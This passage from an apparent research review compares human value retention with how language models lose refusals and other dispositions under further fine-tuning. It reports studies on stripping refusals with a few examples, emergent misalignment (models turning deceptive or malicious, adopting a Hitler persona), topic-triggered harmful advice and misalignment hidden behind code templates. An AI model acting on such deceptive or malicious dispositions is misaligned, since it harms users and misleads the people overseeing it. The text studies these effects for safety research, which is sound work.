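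The timing of the patients' hippocampal damage also limits the test. They acquired their values in childhood and lost hippocampal function decades later, when any transfer to the neocortex would have been over. Their cases count against the idea that values need continual hippocampal replay, but can't show whether replay helped to establish those values. The neocortex may also be able to reactivate old patterns on its own, as some recordings from the visual cortex of rats suggest.

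The test doesn't address synaptic consolidation, which still works in the neocortex after damage to the hippocampus. A man with no hippocampus could stay honest because the relevant neocortical synapses became stable when he was a boy. Blocking synaptic consolidation throughout a person's brain for long enough to test this would be dangerous and unethical, so the best evidence will probably still come from studies of simpler kinds of learning in animals.

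The evidence from patients therefore weakens the version of premise 3 in which hippocampal replay has to keep refreshing a person's values throughout life. A version based on stable synapses remains possible, but mainly because nobody has been able to test it.

### Rehearsal from outside

Human values might last because daily life interleaves practice of them with other learning. A mathematics student, for example, keeps practising decency among family and friends. Other people also correct those who behave badly. Such practice and correction would work for patients with amnesia too, because they still meet other people every day.

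Such reminders could work even if they were rare. In the two-weight unit, plain training on task B cuts the output on task A from 1 to 0.5. If the unit then gets a single example of A, with a learning rate of 0.1, the error of 0.5 raises each weight by 0.05. Another long period of training on B removes the increase in w₁ but leaves the one in w₂. Each reminder therefore shrinks the error on A by a tenth. The output on A is 0.83 after ten reminders and 0.94 after twenty, even though nearly all the training is still on B.

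Replay works because some sets of weights solve both the old and new tasks. Reminders would help less if the new material contradicted the old, as when someone joins a gang that rewards cruelty. In that case, the person's values would probably move towards those of the people around them.

The explanation fits the Dutch evidence that values change most in young adults, who often move to new homes, jobs and friends. Leijen and colleagues suggest that parenthood could be one trigger. But young people may also just be more changeable, and the surveys don't separate the two possibilities. Outside rehearsal does not easily explain why some people keep a value in surroundings that discourage it, such as a prisoner who remains honest among thieves. Some of them may rehearse the value privately, by remembering their families or imagining what they would say, in which case memory would still help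 explain why the value lasts.

### A teaching signal that continues

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI systems that would learn as brains do, argues that values come from innate drives. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he proposes that the cortex learns largely from scratch, while the hypothalamus and brainstem contain a built-in reward function that makes some things feel good and others bad. This function produces hunger and pain and, directly or indirectly, "higher" desires such as compassion and justice.

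Byrnes gives several reasons for tracing even justice to such old parts of the brain. If MuZero, a program that learns games by trial and error, always received zero reward, it would act at random forever and never start fighting for justice. Researchers have also found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that drive aggression, parenting and sociability, and Byrnes expects people to have similar ones. He also cites David Hume's principle that facts alone never imply what anyone ought to do. On Byrnes's view, a cortex that only predicts its inputs would learn facts but have no reason to want anything.

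If Byrnes is right, part of the training that produced a person's values never ends. A child who hits a friend may feel bad when the friend cries, and the same person may react the same way 40 years later, whatever they have studied since. In terms of gradient descent, it is as if one part of the loss function stayed in place through all later training. A chat model's safety training does end, and if the model is later trained on school mathematics, the loss does not measure whether it still refuses harmful requests.

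Evidence about psychopathy gives the idea some support. Greene and Young describe a theory that psychopathy arises mainly because the amygdala, which normally helps people learn to associate actions with distress in others, functions poorly. Psychopaths respond less to other people's distress, and at least some of them fail to distinguish moral rules, such as not hitting, from conventions, such as not talking out of turn. Without a normal response to others' distress, people seem not to acquire ordinary moral concern.

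However, Byrnes's example of MuZero concerns only whether a signal is needed to acquire a value, not whether it is needed to keep one. A program that had already learned chess could keep playing well after its reward became zero, as long as nothing changed its weights. The theory also has to explain why people differ. If we all had the same drives, they would push us towards the same values, but the Dutch survey found that people partly keep their ranks for 12 years. Inherited differences in the strength of drives might account for some of this, and different upbringings for the rest.

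Innate drives can also work against a value. The cells that promote aggression are as innate as those that promote parenting, and a desire for status may tempt someone to lie. A continuing signal would therefore preserve some values better than others. Steven Pinker and other evolutionary psychologists also dispute that the cortex starts out so blank, and think evolution built much more into it. If some moral responses are innate in the cortex, they might last without a continuing signal or much memory.

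The innate signal and outside rehearsal would normally work together, because the brain produces guilt in response to events such as another person's tears. The two explanations make different predictions when the people around someone reward cruelty. Someone who learns only from their reactions should gradually become comfortable with cruelty, but someone who also keeps learning from innate sympathy should still feel some discomfort after years of approval.

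### Selection and dose

People also influence what they learn from. Someone who values honesty may avoid dishonest friends, refuse a job that requires lying or dismiss an argument for fraud. Smallenbroek and colleagues describe a study of English police trainees, who were measured before training and nine months later. The results suggest that people further develop values they already hold. A model doesn't choose its fine-tuning data. But selection can't be the whole explanation, because children don't choose their schools and soldiers may be sent to wars they didn't choose.

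People may learn new material in small amounts compared with fine-tuning. A 150-hour course takes up less than 3 percent of the roughly 5,800 hours a person is awake in a year, while every update in a fine-tuning run can come from the new material. Nobody has a common unit for comparing the two, and small amounts of learning add up over a lifetime. The small amount could explain why values survive one course, but it isn't enough on its own to explain why they survive 40 years of work in an unrelated profession.

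### Which observations would separate the explanations

Each explanation predicts that values should weaken under different conditions.

| Explanation | Values should weaken when | A useful comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Hippocampal replay | A person learns a lot without a working hippocampus | Patients who learn different amounts after similar damage |
| Outside rehearsal | Nothing in daily life calls for the value | People before and after long isolation |
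| Continuing innate signal | The signal stops | Patients followed from soon after damage to emotional areas |
| Selection | People can't choose what they are exposed to | Conscripts picked by lottery and those passed over |
| Low dose | New learning fills nearly all waking hours | The same course taught part-time and by full immersion |

Isolation is useful because it removes the chances to act on a value without rewarding the opposite. A researcher who spends a winter alone at a weather station can't be generous to anyone, but isn't rewarded for selfishness either. If the researcher's generosity returned at full strength in the spring, something inside the person must have preserved it. Studying people with amnesia in similar isolation could then show whether the hippocampus was responsible, though few such people exist and it would be wrong to isolate them for a study. Nursing homes might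 provide a milder version, because some residents have far more visitors than others.

How quickly conduct changes after brain damage could help test whether an innate signal keeps teaching people to care about others. If an injury removes such a signal, the old learning should survive at first and then wear away over months or years as new learning disturbs it. If the injured area is instead needed whenever a person acts on their values, conduct should change at once and then stay much the same. It would be hard to distinguish these possibilities in frontotemporal dementia because the disease progresses, but a stroke or other sudden injury could allow it. Researchers would need to test patients soon after the injury and again for several years. They would also need to ask relatives about the patients' conduct, since patients with frontal damage can often still give the right answers when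 asked for moral judgments.

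## What happens to a language model's dispositions when training continues?

Premise 4 of the argument from memory is that language models lose their dispositions because they lack the mechanisms that protect memories in brains. This assumes that the loss is a kind of forgetting. Further training can change a model's behavior in at least three ways, and people often call all of them forgetting.

### Disturbance, contradiction and a change of character

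New training data can disturb an unrelated disposition, as when training on school mathematics weakens a model's refusals. The data can also contradict a disposition. For example, a model trained on answers to harmful requests learns to answer such requests. A model can also generalize from narrow data to a different character, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned a chat model to write computer code with hidden security flaws. The model then became deceptive and gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to code.

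The theory of catastrophic forgetting applies best to disturbance. In the two-weight unit, training on task B harmed task A even though one set of weights solves both, so the harm was avoidable. When the new data contradict the old, some of the change is unavoidable, because no model can both refuse and answer the same request. Even a learner with perfect memory would have to change its behavior, as a driver does after moving to a country where people drive on the other side of the road. In such cases, the theory can explain only why the change spreads to requests that the new data did not include.

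Emergent misalignment fits the theory worst. The overlap that makes networks forget also makes them generalize, so it can explain why training on code affects advice at all, but not why the model takes on a recognizably malicious character instead of becoming confused.

One explanation, which Evans gives in an interview with Qureshi (2026), is that a chat model simulates an assistant with a certain personality, and fine-tuning can change which personality fits the data best. Suppose a character who is malicious only when programming and one who is malicious in general would write the same flawed code, but the second is 100 times as common in the pretraining text. Fine-tuning on that code would then leave the second character 100 times as likely as the first. When OpenAI repeated the experiment, its model wrote in its reasoning that it needed to adopt a "bad boy persona". Evans doesn't think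 this is the full explanation, because networks can also learn very specific habits.

Another of his team's experiments is hard to describe as forgetting. They trained a model on 90 harmless biographical facts, such as a favourite composer, that together matched Adolf Hitler. The model began to call itself Adolf Hitler and express his political views, although the researchers had kept politics out of the data. It could also name his mother. This knowledge must have come from pretraining, so the change in the model's character depended on old learning that was still intact.

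A model can also keep its old character after further training. The team trained a model on a mix of ordinary recipes and harmful ones, and the harmful ones always involved fish or seafood. When asked how to make money quickly, the model suggested freelancing, but when the question was about the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships. The model had kept its normal behavior and added harmful behavior that was triggered by topics related to the sea.

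In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of fine-tuning two small models on harmless data and on the kind of bad advice that researchers use to study emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned all the weights, and another model then graded the fine-tuned models' answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5 (very harmful).

| Fine-tuning data | Average grade, Qwen3-1.7B | Average grade, Llama-3.2-3B |
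|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Summaries of conversations | 2.15 | 1.77 |
| 100 general instructions | 2.92 | 1.76 |
| 100 school mathematics problems | 3.42 | 1.38 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 |

The content of the data mattered far more for the Llama model than further training itself, but training the Qwen model on mathematics did almost as much harm as training it on bad advice. A harmful answer after fine-tuning is therefore not enough to tell which process produced it.

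### Refusals after harmless fine-tuning

Early evidence that further training can disturb a model's dispositions comes from *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023). The researchers fine-tuned two chat models on Alpaca and Dolly, collections of ordinary instructions with helpful answers. They then gave the models 330 harmful requests and measured the share of answers that GPT-4 assigned the worst of five grades. After one pass through Alpaca, that share rose from 5.5 to 31.8 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3 to 16.1 percent for Llama-2-7b-Chat. Dolly had a slightly smaller effect. Refusals of requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were among the most easily lost.

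Qi and colleagues suggested two possible causes, catastrophic forgetting and a tension between being helpful and being harmless. The second makes it harder to tell whether further training disturbed a model's dispositions or contradicted them. Every example in Alpaca shows an assistant doing what the user asked, so the data might teach a model always to comply, even if none of the requests are harmful. Training on school mathematics might have the same effect, but more weakly.

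Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, found much larger losses in newer models after training on only 100 Alpaca examples. They made five passes through the examples in batches of 20, which changes the weights just 25 times. They also tried LoRA, which freezes the model's own weights and learns a small correction to each block of them. For a block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a correction of rank 16 has 131,072 adjustable numbers instead of about 16.8 million. The table gives the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers, and the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

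| Fine-tuning | Attack success, Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B | Attack success, Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 68.6% | 7.3% | 74.3% |
| 100 examples, all weights | 75.4% | 55.0% | 63.6% | 69.7% |
| 5,000 examples, all weights | 71.2% | 28.0% | 57.9% | 50.6% |
| 100 examples, LoRA | 2.4% | 68.2% | 4.5% | 74.2% |
| 5,000 examples, LoRA | 44.8% | 65.3% | 9.1% | 71.7% |

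With 100 examples, the losses depended almost entirely on the fine-tuning method. With 5,000 examples, LoRA no longer protected the Llama model, though the Qwen model still refused most requests. *RefusalGuard* reports a similar loss for the same Llama model after LoRA training on medical questions, with attack success rates of 33 to 38 percent on three sets of requests.

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, found a more reassuring result. They fine-tuned four models with LoRA and judged the training by accuracy on the new task, as a company adapting a model would. After training, the two models with 8 billion weights were about as safe as before, and one with 4 billion was safer. Only the smallest, with 1 billion, became less safe on average. Safety generally worsened during the first two passes through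 the data and then improved, so an experiment that stops after one pass may measure safety near its lowest point.

They also found errors in the grading. Models trained on multiple-choice questions sometimes replied to a dangerous request with a single letter, and the automatic judge classed many of these replies as unsafe. Such a model has become less competent, but it isn't helping anyone do harm. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) had already found that trivial changes to the set-up could alter safety test results surprisingly often. A single percentage for the effect of harmless fine-tuning would therefore mean little.

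The problem also occurs in medical models, which weren't built to study it. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) compares two of them with the general models they were made from. On a score where higher is safer, the smaller medical model got 4.50 and its original 5.60, while the larger, with 32 billion weights, got 4.85 and its original 6.40. The larger medical model was still safer than the smaller one, but its size didn't prevent the loss. Losing refusals is common after harmless fine-tuning but not inevitable. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), three families of medical models were less safe than their originals, but another, UltraMedical, was consistently safer.

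### Refusals that depend on the first few words

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each choice affects the next. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes the choice of the first few tokens. Llama-2-7B-Chat, for instance, began 96.1 percent of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

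To find out how much those openings matter, the researchers tested the base version of the model, which had received no safety training. It gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of the requests. When they started each of its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1 percent. The base model had already learned from ordinary text that people who begin with an apology rarely do what they were asked. Safety training could therefore achieve most of its effect by making such openings more likely.

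The predictions of the safety-trained and base models differed most over the first few tokens of a harmful answer, and much less further on. Qi and colleagues trace this to how developers train refusals. People don't write example replies that start to comply and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal never produces other openings, so it receives no penalty for what would have followed them.

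This could explain why harmless data weaken refusals so quickly. A helpful answer to an ordinary question almost never opens with an apology, so each example makes the model slightly less likely to begin with a refusal, and the opening words are where safety training had its effect. Qi and colleagues confirmed that fine-tuning changes the first tokens most, but they measured this on harmful data.

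Safety training doesn't have to be shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a method that presents the safety examples in stages. Across three models, it suppressed unsafe answers about three times as strongly in total as the standard method. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, the average suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0. Shallow training may therefore partly explain what premise 4 attributes to a lack of consolidation.

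### Is it all gradient interference?

According to a 2026 argument in AI safety, the loss of safety behaviour and catastrophic forgetting are the same process. A model's refusals are stored in the same weights as everything else it has learned, and Peng and colleagues' explanation of forgetting does not depend on whether the old learning was about pictures or harmful requests. Researchers in the two fields have also arrived at similar remedies, but this is weak evidence because the same remedy can work on problems with different causes.

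The argument's proponent tested it on a small transformer, the type of network used in language models. The network learned an ordinary task and a habit of refusing, then trained on an unrelated task. In three nearly identical runs, refusal failed at steps 210, 2,000 and 300. But the refusal margin, or how much higher the network scored refusing than complying, declined smoothly in all three, halving every 40 to 150 steps. It started at about 10 and ended at 1.04, 0.81 and −6.43.

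A network that picks the higher-scoring option refuses a request as long as the margin for that request is above zero, so its replies don't show whether the margin is 10 or 1. The halving may also explain the erratic timing. A margin that starts at 10 and halves every 100 steps is 1.25 after 300 steps and 0.16 after 600. By then it is falling so slowly that small random fluctuations determine when it crosses zero. If large models behave this way, one that still refuses every request in a safety test could be close to failing.

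Other results of the experiment fit the argument less well. The network's accuracy on the ordinary task fell below 90 percent within 20 steps, so refusal was far more durable. When the new task used a separate vocabulary, refusal failed in only one of three runs, but performance on the ordinary task dropped just as quickly as before, which is surprising if shared inputs cause the damage. The experiment used only three runs of a tiny network and a hand-made habit, so it can illustrate the idea but not establish it for language models.

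A measurement on real language models seems to contradict the argument. In *SafeGrad*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the direction in which a new task pushes the weights with the direction that would improve safety. They measured the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. With harmless data the cosine was 0.02, so there was no conflict on average. It fell to −0.05 when a quarter of the data were harmful and to −0.16 when all of them were. This suggests that gradients clearly conflict when new training contradicts earlier training, but not when it only disturbs it.

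However, a cosine near zero doesn't rule out interference. When the two-weight unit has finished learning task A, the gradient of A's loss is zero, so task B's gradient can't oppose it. After the first small step on B, the cosine between the two gradients is −0.71. The cosine therefore depends on when researchers measure it. An average over millions of weights can also hide a conflict in the few directions that matter most for refusals.

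To test the role of conflict, Guo and colleagues ranked Alpaca examples by how closely their gradients matched those of harmful data and trained the Llama model on the 100 that matched least. Its attack success rate rose to 52.7 percent, compared with 76.2 percent for 100 random examples. With another ranking method, it rose to 66.7 percent. Conflict makes the loss worse, but avoiding the examples that conflict most at the start of training prevents only part of it.

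Springer and colleagues explain how training can damage safety even if its first step doesn't change the weights that safety depends on. Suppose refusals depend only on the weight w₂ and work best when it is 0. Both weights start at 0, and the new task's loss near that point is −w₁ − w₁w₂. The slope for w₂ is −w₁, which is zero at first, so the first step changes only w₁. That step makes w₁ positive, so later steps also increase w₂, which weakens refusals. With a learning rate of 0.1, w₂ is 0 after one step, 0.01 after two, 0.03 after three and 0.06 after four.

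At first w₂ grows with the square of the training time. By the curvature formula from the two-weight example, the harm to refusals is proportional to w₂², so it grows with the fourth power of the time. Doubling the time multiplies the harm by 16, which could make a gradual process look like a sudden collapse. Springer and colleagues prove that the same fourth-power growth occurs in large networks if the new task's loss curves towards the sensitive directions. The proof covers only the early part of training and can't establish how often real tasks meet that condition. Their Llama model changed little after training on mathematics, which suggests that some tasks don't meet it, or that the effect can be too weak to matter.

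Gradient interference therefore explains disturbance well, even where the initial conflict is close to zero. But not every loss of safety behaviour is the same process. A model that adopts Hitler's opinions has learned something new from its data, and a remedy that only protected old weights would not address that learning directly.

### How much knowledge survives

*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) measured how much knowledge language models lose as developers train them in stages. It used about 100 sets of questions to compare almost 30 models with the earlier versions they were trained from.

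They counted individual questions because averages can hide forgetting. If a model loses the answers to 15 percent of the questions and learns the answers to another 5 percent, its score falls by only 10 points. They also corrected for lucky guesses. Suppose this score fell from 80 to 70 percent on questions with four options. Random guesses are wrong three times as often as they are right, so the 20 percent of wrong answers before training imply that about 6.7 percent were right by luck. If 30 percent of those lucky answers are wrong after training, guessing accounts for 2 of the 15 percentage points, and the model has forgotten the answers to about 13 percent of the questions.

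By this measure, most stages caused low to moderate forgetting, where moderate means 10 to 20 percent. This held when developers trained a general model further on code or mathematics, or taught it to follow instructions or reason step by step. Larger models generally forgot less. Models forgot more about culture and some kinds of factual knowledge, but often improved a good deal at mathematics and logic. Harmon and colleagues note that most earlier studies of language models reported much heavier forgetting but did not train models the way developers usually do.

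One exception was a mathematics model that forgot a lot in many subjects, mainly because it no longer followed the instructions in the question and sometimes produced random text in several languages. So some of the measured forgetting may be a failure to give answers that the model still has. The study also tested knowledge, not conduct, so a model could pass every test even if it had stopped refusing any requests.

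### Are dispositions more fragile than knowledge?

In experiments by Guo and colleagues, refusals were more fragile than knowledge within the same models. Guessing alone gives a score of 25 percent on MMLU, so the knowledge scores have to be corrected for it. After that correction, the Llama model lost 31 percent of its knowledge and 74 percent of its refusals when trained on 100 examples, while the Qwen model lost 9 percent of its knowledge and 61 percent of its refusals.

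After 5,000 examples, the Llama model had lost 93 percent of its knowledge and 69 percent of its refusals, while the Qwen model had lost 48 percent of its knowledge and 55 percent of its refusals. Severe enough training destroys both, or at least the ability to show them in a test, but refusals are lost first.

One possible reason is that models learn refusals from far less data than they learn facts. Guo and colleagues gave some models additional safety training, on either 256 or 10,000 examples, until they refused every test request. After further training on 100 Alpaca examples, the Llama model given 256 safety examples answered 85.7 percent of harmful requests, and the one given 10,000 answered 59.6 percent. For Qwen the figures were 72.4 and 67.5 percent, both worse than the 63.6 percent for the Qwen model without additional safety training. More examples of the same kind of refusal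 helped a little, but they are evidently not enough to make refusals last.

Refusals might also be vulnerable because models learn them after nearly everything else. To test this, the researchers taught the models science questions and news articles at the same late stage. The Qwen model's score on the news rose from 32.1 to 39.4, and training on the 100 Alpaca examples lowered it only to 37.9. The Llama model's news score rose just 1.6 points and then fell 6.4. Late learning can therefore survive further training, but the evidence is limited because the Qwen news result is the only clear case and the models already knew most of the science.

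Guo and colleagues favour the explanation that refusals depend on fewer directions in the network than factual answers do. They estimated curvature with the Fisher information, which elastic weight consolidation also uses. For refusals, 49 percent of the curvature lay along the single steepest direction in each block of weights, compared with 27 percent for science questions. After training on the 100 Alpaca examples, the steepest curvature in part of the last layer had grown 11.2-fold for refusals but only 1.2-fold for science questions. A small change to the weights in the wrong direction would then affect refusals much more than factual answers.

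A weakness of this comparison is that refusals all sound alike, while answers to science questions differ, so the gradients for refusals would point in similar directions whatever the refusals were about. A better control would be a harmless habit with equally uniform wording, such as opening every reply about cooking with the same phrase. If that habit faded as quickly as refusals, the cause would be the uniform wording rather than anything special about safety.

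Practice probably matters as well, since ordinary instructions exercise a model's helpfulness but never call for a refusal. Helpfulness comes from late training as much as refusal does, yet nobody reports that training on Alpaca removes it. So the evidence shows only that refusal, one narrow disposition, is fragile when the new data never exercise it and the training changes all the weights. There are far fewer measurements of broader dispositions, such as honesty with users, and the experiments on emergent misalignment suggest that the main danger to them comes from what the new data imply about the assistant's character.

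## Is the old learning erased or only hidden?

A learner may fail to produce an old answer under the conditions of a test but still retain some of the learning behind it. For example, after the two-weight unit trains on task A and then on task B, it outputs 0.5 on A instead of 1. It fails a test that accepts only answers within 0.05 of the correct one, and so does a new unit with both weights at zero. But the trained unit still has w₂ at 0.5, where training on A left it.

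Researchers can test whether old learning survives by timing how quickly a learner relearns the material, by searching its internal activity for the old information, or by making a small change and seeing whether the old performance returns. All three methods need a comparison with a learner that never learned the material, because it might also learn quickly or improve after a small change.

### Relearning

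The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus introduced the measure of savings in the 19th century. If a learner needs N₀ steps to learn something and N₁ steps to relearn it, the savings are (N₀ − N₁)/N₀. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step on task A removes a fifth of the two-weight unit's error. A new unit needs 14 steps to get within 0.05 of the right answer, while the unit that learned A and then lost it through training on B needs 11, so the savings are 3/14, or 21 percent. A unit trained only on B would also need 14 steps, so the savings must come from the earlier training on A.

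Hetherington and Seidenberg's arithmetic network showed savings, but later work found that some networks forget more completely. The rats that learned two intervals one after the other also showed no savings. Researchers therefore have to measure savings in each case, and even large savings don't show where in the network the old learning survived.

### Reading an old task from inside a network

In an image network, the early layers turn a picture into features and the output layer turns the features into an answer. Suppose the activity of one hidden unit is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the output is this activity multiplied by a weight v. If later training reduces v from 1 to 0, the output no longer distinguishes cats from dogs, but the hidden unit still does. Setting v back to 1 would fully restore the skill.

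Researchers look for surviving information by freezing a network and training a simple classifier, called a linear probe, on its internal activity. Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads collapse, features stay*, call forgetting "shallow" if a probe can still recover the old task and "deep" if it can't. In their image networks, mixing a few stored pictures from old tasks into the new training prevented most deep forgetting, but preventing shallow forgetting took far more pictures. Many boundaries can separate a handful of stored cat and dog pictures, and the output layer may learn one that misclassifies other cats and dogs.

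*What are the real problems of continual learning?* cites several similar findings, in which interference was strongest near the output and retraining the output layer recovered the old task fairly easily. But a successful probe doesn't prove that the network remembers the old task, because the probe itself learns from examples of that task, and a network that never trained on it might also have features that separate its classes. Lanzillotta and colleagues, for instance, found almost no deep forgetting in pretrained networks, but many of the features their probes used may have come from pretraining.

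Hidden information can also disappear later. In Lanzillotta and colleagues' theory, what remains of an old task without replay lies in directions that the new training doesn't use. Many developers apply weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, and late in training this multiplies the average remaining signal by

(1 − ηλ)ᵗ

after t steps, where η is the learning rate and λ the strength of the decay. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, 61 percent of the signal is left after 10,000 steps and less than 1 percent after 100,000.

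Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, distinguish features that later layers misread from features that the network no longer represents clearly. Retraining the later layers can correct a misreading, but it can't restore a feature that has faded. They treat each feature i as a vector φᵢ, whose length is the feature's strength, and measure how cleanly the network represents it by

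Cᵢ = (φᵢ · φᵢ)² / Σⱼ (φᵢ · φⱼ)²

The sum covers all the features, including i itself. For two features of strength 1 at an angle of 60 degrees, C is 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.8. If one of them fades to half its original strength, its C falls to 0.5, and at a tenth of its original strength, its C is 0.04.

Masip and colleagues then trained an image network on ten kinds of picture, two at a time, and rebuilt the classifier for each old task using the network's changed features. If the only problem had been misreading, this should have restored the old tasks. It restored only the first, which shared features with the second, and hardly helped with the others. They conclude that fading was the main cause of forgetting in this network, though they call the result preliminary.

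Differences in the output layer can reconcile the two studies. Masip and colleagues' network had a separate output layer for each task, so training on a new task could not overwrite those for old tasks. Lanzillotta and colleagues found a much smaller gap between probes and outputs when networks had separate output layers. Shallow forgetting is therefore common where tasks share an output layer, as they do in a language model, but it isn't the only kind of forgetting.

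### Facts that a language model seems to lose

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) use "spurious forgetting" to mean a loss of performance without a matching loss of knowledge. They trained a small language model on the birthdays, universities and employers of 100,000 invented people, then taught it to answer questions about them. When they next trained it on 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100 percent to about 10 percent within 150 training steps.

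To find out whether the model still held the facts, researchers retrained it on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. The retraining could restore the model's ability to answer such questions, but it contained none of the answers in the test. Accuracy returned to nearly 100 percent when the retraining followed the first 150 steps of the new training, and to 96 percent when it followed the last. This is strong evidence that the model still held the facts, because it could not have produced thousands of correct birthdays by chance.

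*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) shows how facts can be hidden this way. A model learned two sets of facts, A and B, whose answers came from different groups of words. It then trained on new facts whose answers all came from B's group. Recall of A collapsed, partly recovered even though A never reappeared in training, and then slowly declined.

Suppose the model scores three cities as someone's hometown: Boston, the correct answer, gets 5, Chicago 2 and Denver 1. Of the three, only Denver is in the group of cities that the new training uses as answers. If that training adds 6 to every city in the group, Denver scores 7 and the model gives the wrong answer. Boston still scores higher than Chicago, so subtracting 6 from every city in the group recovers this fact and every other fact that the same shift hid. If the training instead lowers Boston to 3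 and raises Chicago to 4 for this person, and makes different changes for everyone else, no single correction will recover the facts.

Both kinds of change occurred. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the shift that the old facts shared, the collapse disappeared but the slow decline remained. The partial recovery during training depended on normalization, a step in language models that keeps the overall size of a layer's activity fixed. With that size fixed, a large shared shift leaves less room for the activity that distinguishes one person from another. The model needs those distinctions to get the new facts right, so further training reduces the shift.

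They also tested OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained model with a billion weights. Its old facts came back during training on invented people with random employers and cities, but not during training on real products, where the shared shift stays useful because the kind of product is a clue to the kind of manufacturer. In both cases, removing the single strongest direction from the change in each block of weights restored most of the old facts, while removing a random direction had no effect.

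Ordinary fine-tuning data probably resemble the products more than the invented people. With Alpaca, for instance, a general shift towards compliance would stay useful throughout training. If refusals are hidden in this way, more of the same training probably won't bring them back. This is a guess based on experiments on facts, using only one pretrained model.

### Refusals that ten examples restore

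Zheng and colleagues also tried to recover refusals. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that recast it as an absolutely obedient agent, and the share of harmful requests it resisted fell from 100 percent to zero. They then trained it on ten harmful requests paired with refusals, and the share rose to about 99 percent. They argue that ten examples could hardly have erased the effects of safety training on more than 100,000 examples.

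The recovery is weaker evidence that old learning survives than the birthday experiment is. A model can't work out an unknown person's birthday from other people's, but it can generalize from ten refusals to other harmful requests. Qi and colleagues' test of a base model suggests that it may also have learned how to refuse before any safety training. To show that the original safety training had survived, researchers would have to give the same ten examples to the base model. If it also reached 99 percent, the examples would have created the tendency to refuse instead of uncovering an old one.

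Restoring the refusals took the same number of examples, repeated the same number of times, as removing them. The disposition may be easy to recover simply because a little training can switch it in either direction.

### Drift back towards pretraining

Safety training comes late, so a model's oldest learning is what it learned in pretraining. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that further training tends to return a model to its pretrained behavior, a tendency they call elasticity. They compare the datasets a model has learned from to springs joined end to end. The same force stretches a stiff spring less than a loose one, and a larger dataset acts as a stiffer spring:

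force ∝ (size of dataset) × (change in the model's fit to it)

If the pretraining data were 10,000 times as large as the safety data, a small disturbance would change the model's fit to the safety data 10,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data.

Ji and colleagues saved three versions of each model during fine-tuning, then trained later versions on the answers of earlier ones, and earlier versions on the answers of later ones. In all 27 comparisons, covering three models and three datasets, the training loss was lower when a later version was trained on an earlier one's answers. For Llama-2-7B with Alpaca, training the third version on the first's answers gave a loss of 0.167, and the reverse gave 0.235. The difference was sometimes tiny, though, and could arise if earlier versions gave more predictable answers, because predictable answers also lower the loss.

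In another test, they trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe conversation and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with the most safe training started out safest, but they lost safety fastest and ended up less safe than the others. A very safe model makes large errors on unsafe data, which cause large updates. That might be the only reason for the fast fall, but it wouldn't explain why these models ended up less safe. Larger models, and those with more pretraining, also lost safety faster at first and more slowly afterwards.

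These experiments used data that contradicted the safety training, so they don't show that a model returns to its earlier behavior when it trains on school mathematics. The theorem behind the comparison with springs also ignores the order of training, because it treats the datasets as if the model learned them all together. And fine-tuned models don't revert in every respect, since training on Alpaca leaves their helpfulness intact.

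If Ji and colleagues are even roughly right, a chat model that stops refusing has kept its oldest learning and lost a small, recent addition to it. The model is more like a new employee who forgets a company rule from last week's training and goes back to old habits than like an adult who loses the values of childhood, which is the usual comparison. According to Premise 4, models lose dispositions because they lack protection for old learning. In this case, though, the old learning survives very well and may even help explain why the new disposition doesn't last.

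### Repairing a misaligned model

Good conduct can come back quickly too. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4o that became broadly misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Further training on about 120 examples of secure code made it pass the misalignment test again. Training on the same amount of correct but unrelated health advice instead left only 0.5 percent of its answers misaligned.

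The repair was incomplete. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of bad behavior had not returned to their original level after 180 steps. The model repaired with health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. The health advice seems to have stopped the bad behavior from spreading to other subjects without fully removing the habit of writing insecure code.

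Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, gave misaligned models far more repair training, up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The repaired GPT-4o looked almost normal on the standard questions. When the researchers asked it to answer inside a template resembling computer code, 0.41 percent of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without the template. The original GPT-4o gave none under the same conditions. The remaining rate is low, but testing without the template would have missed most of it.

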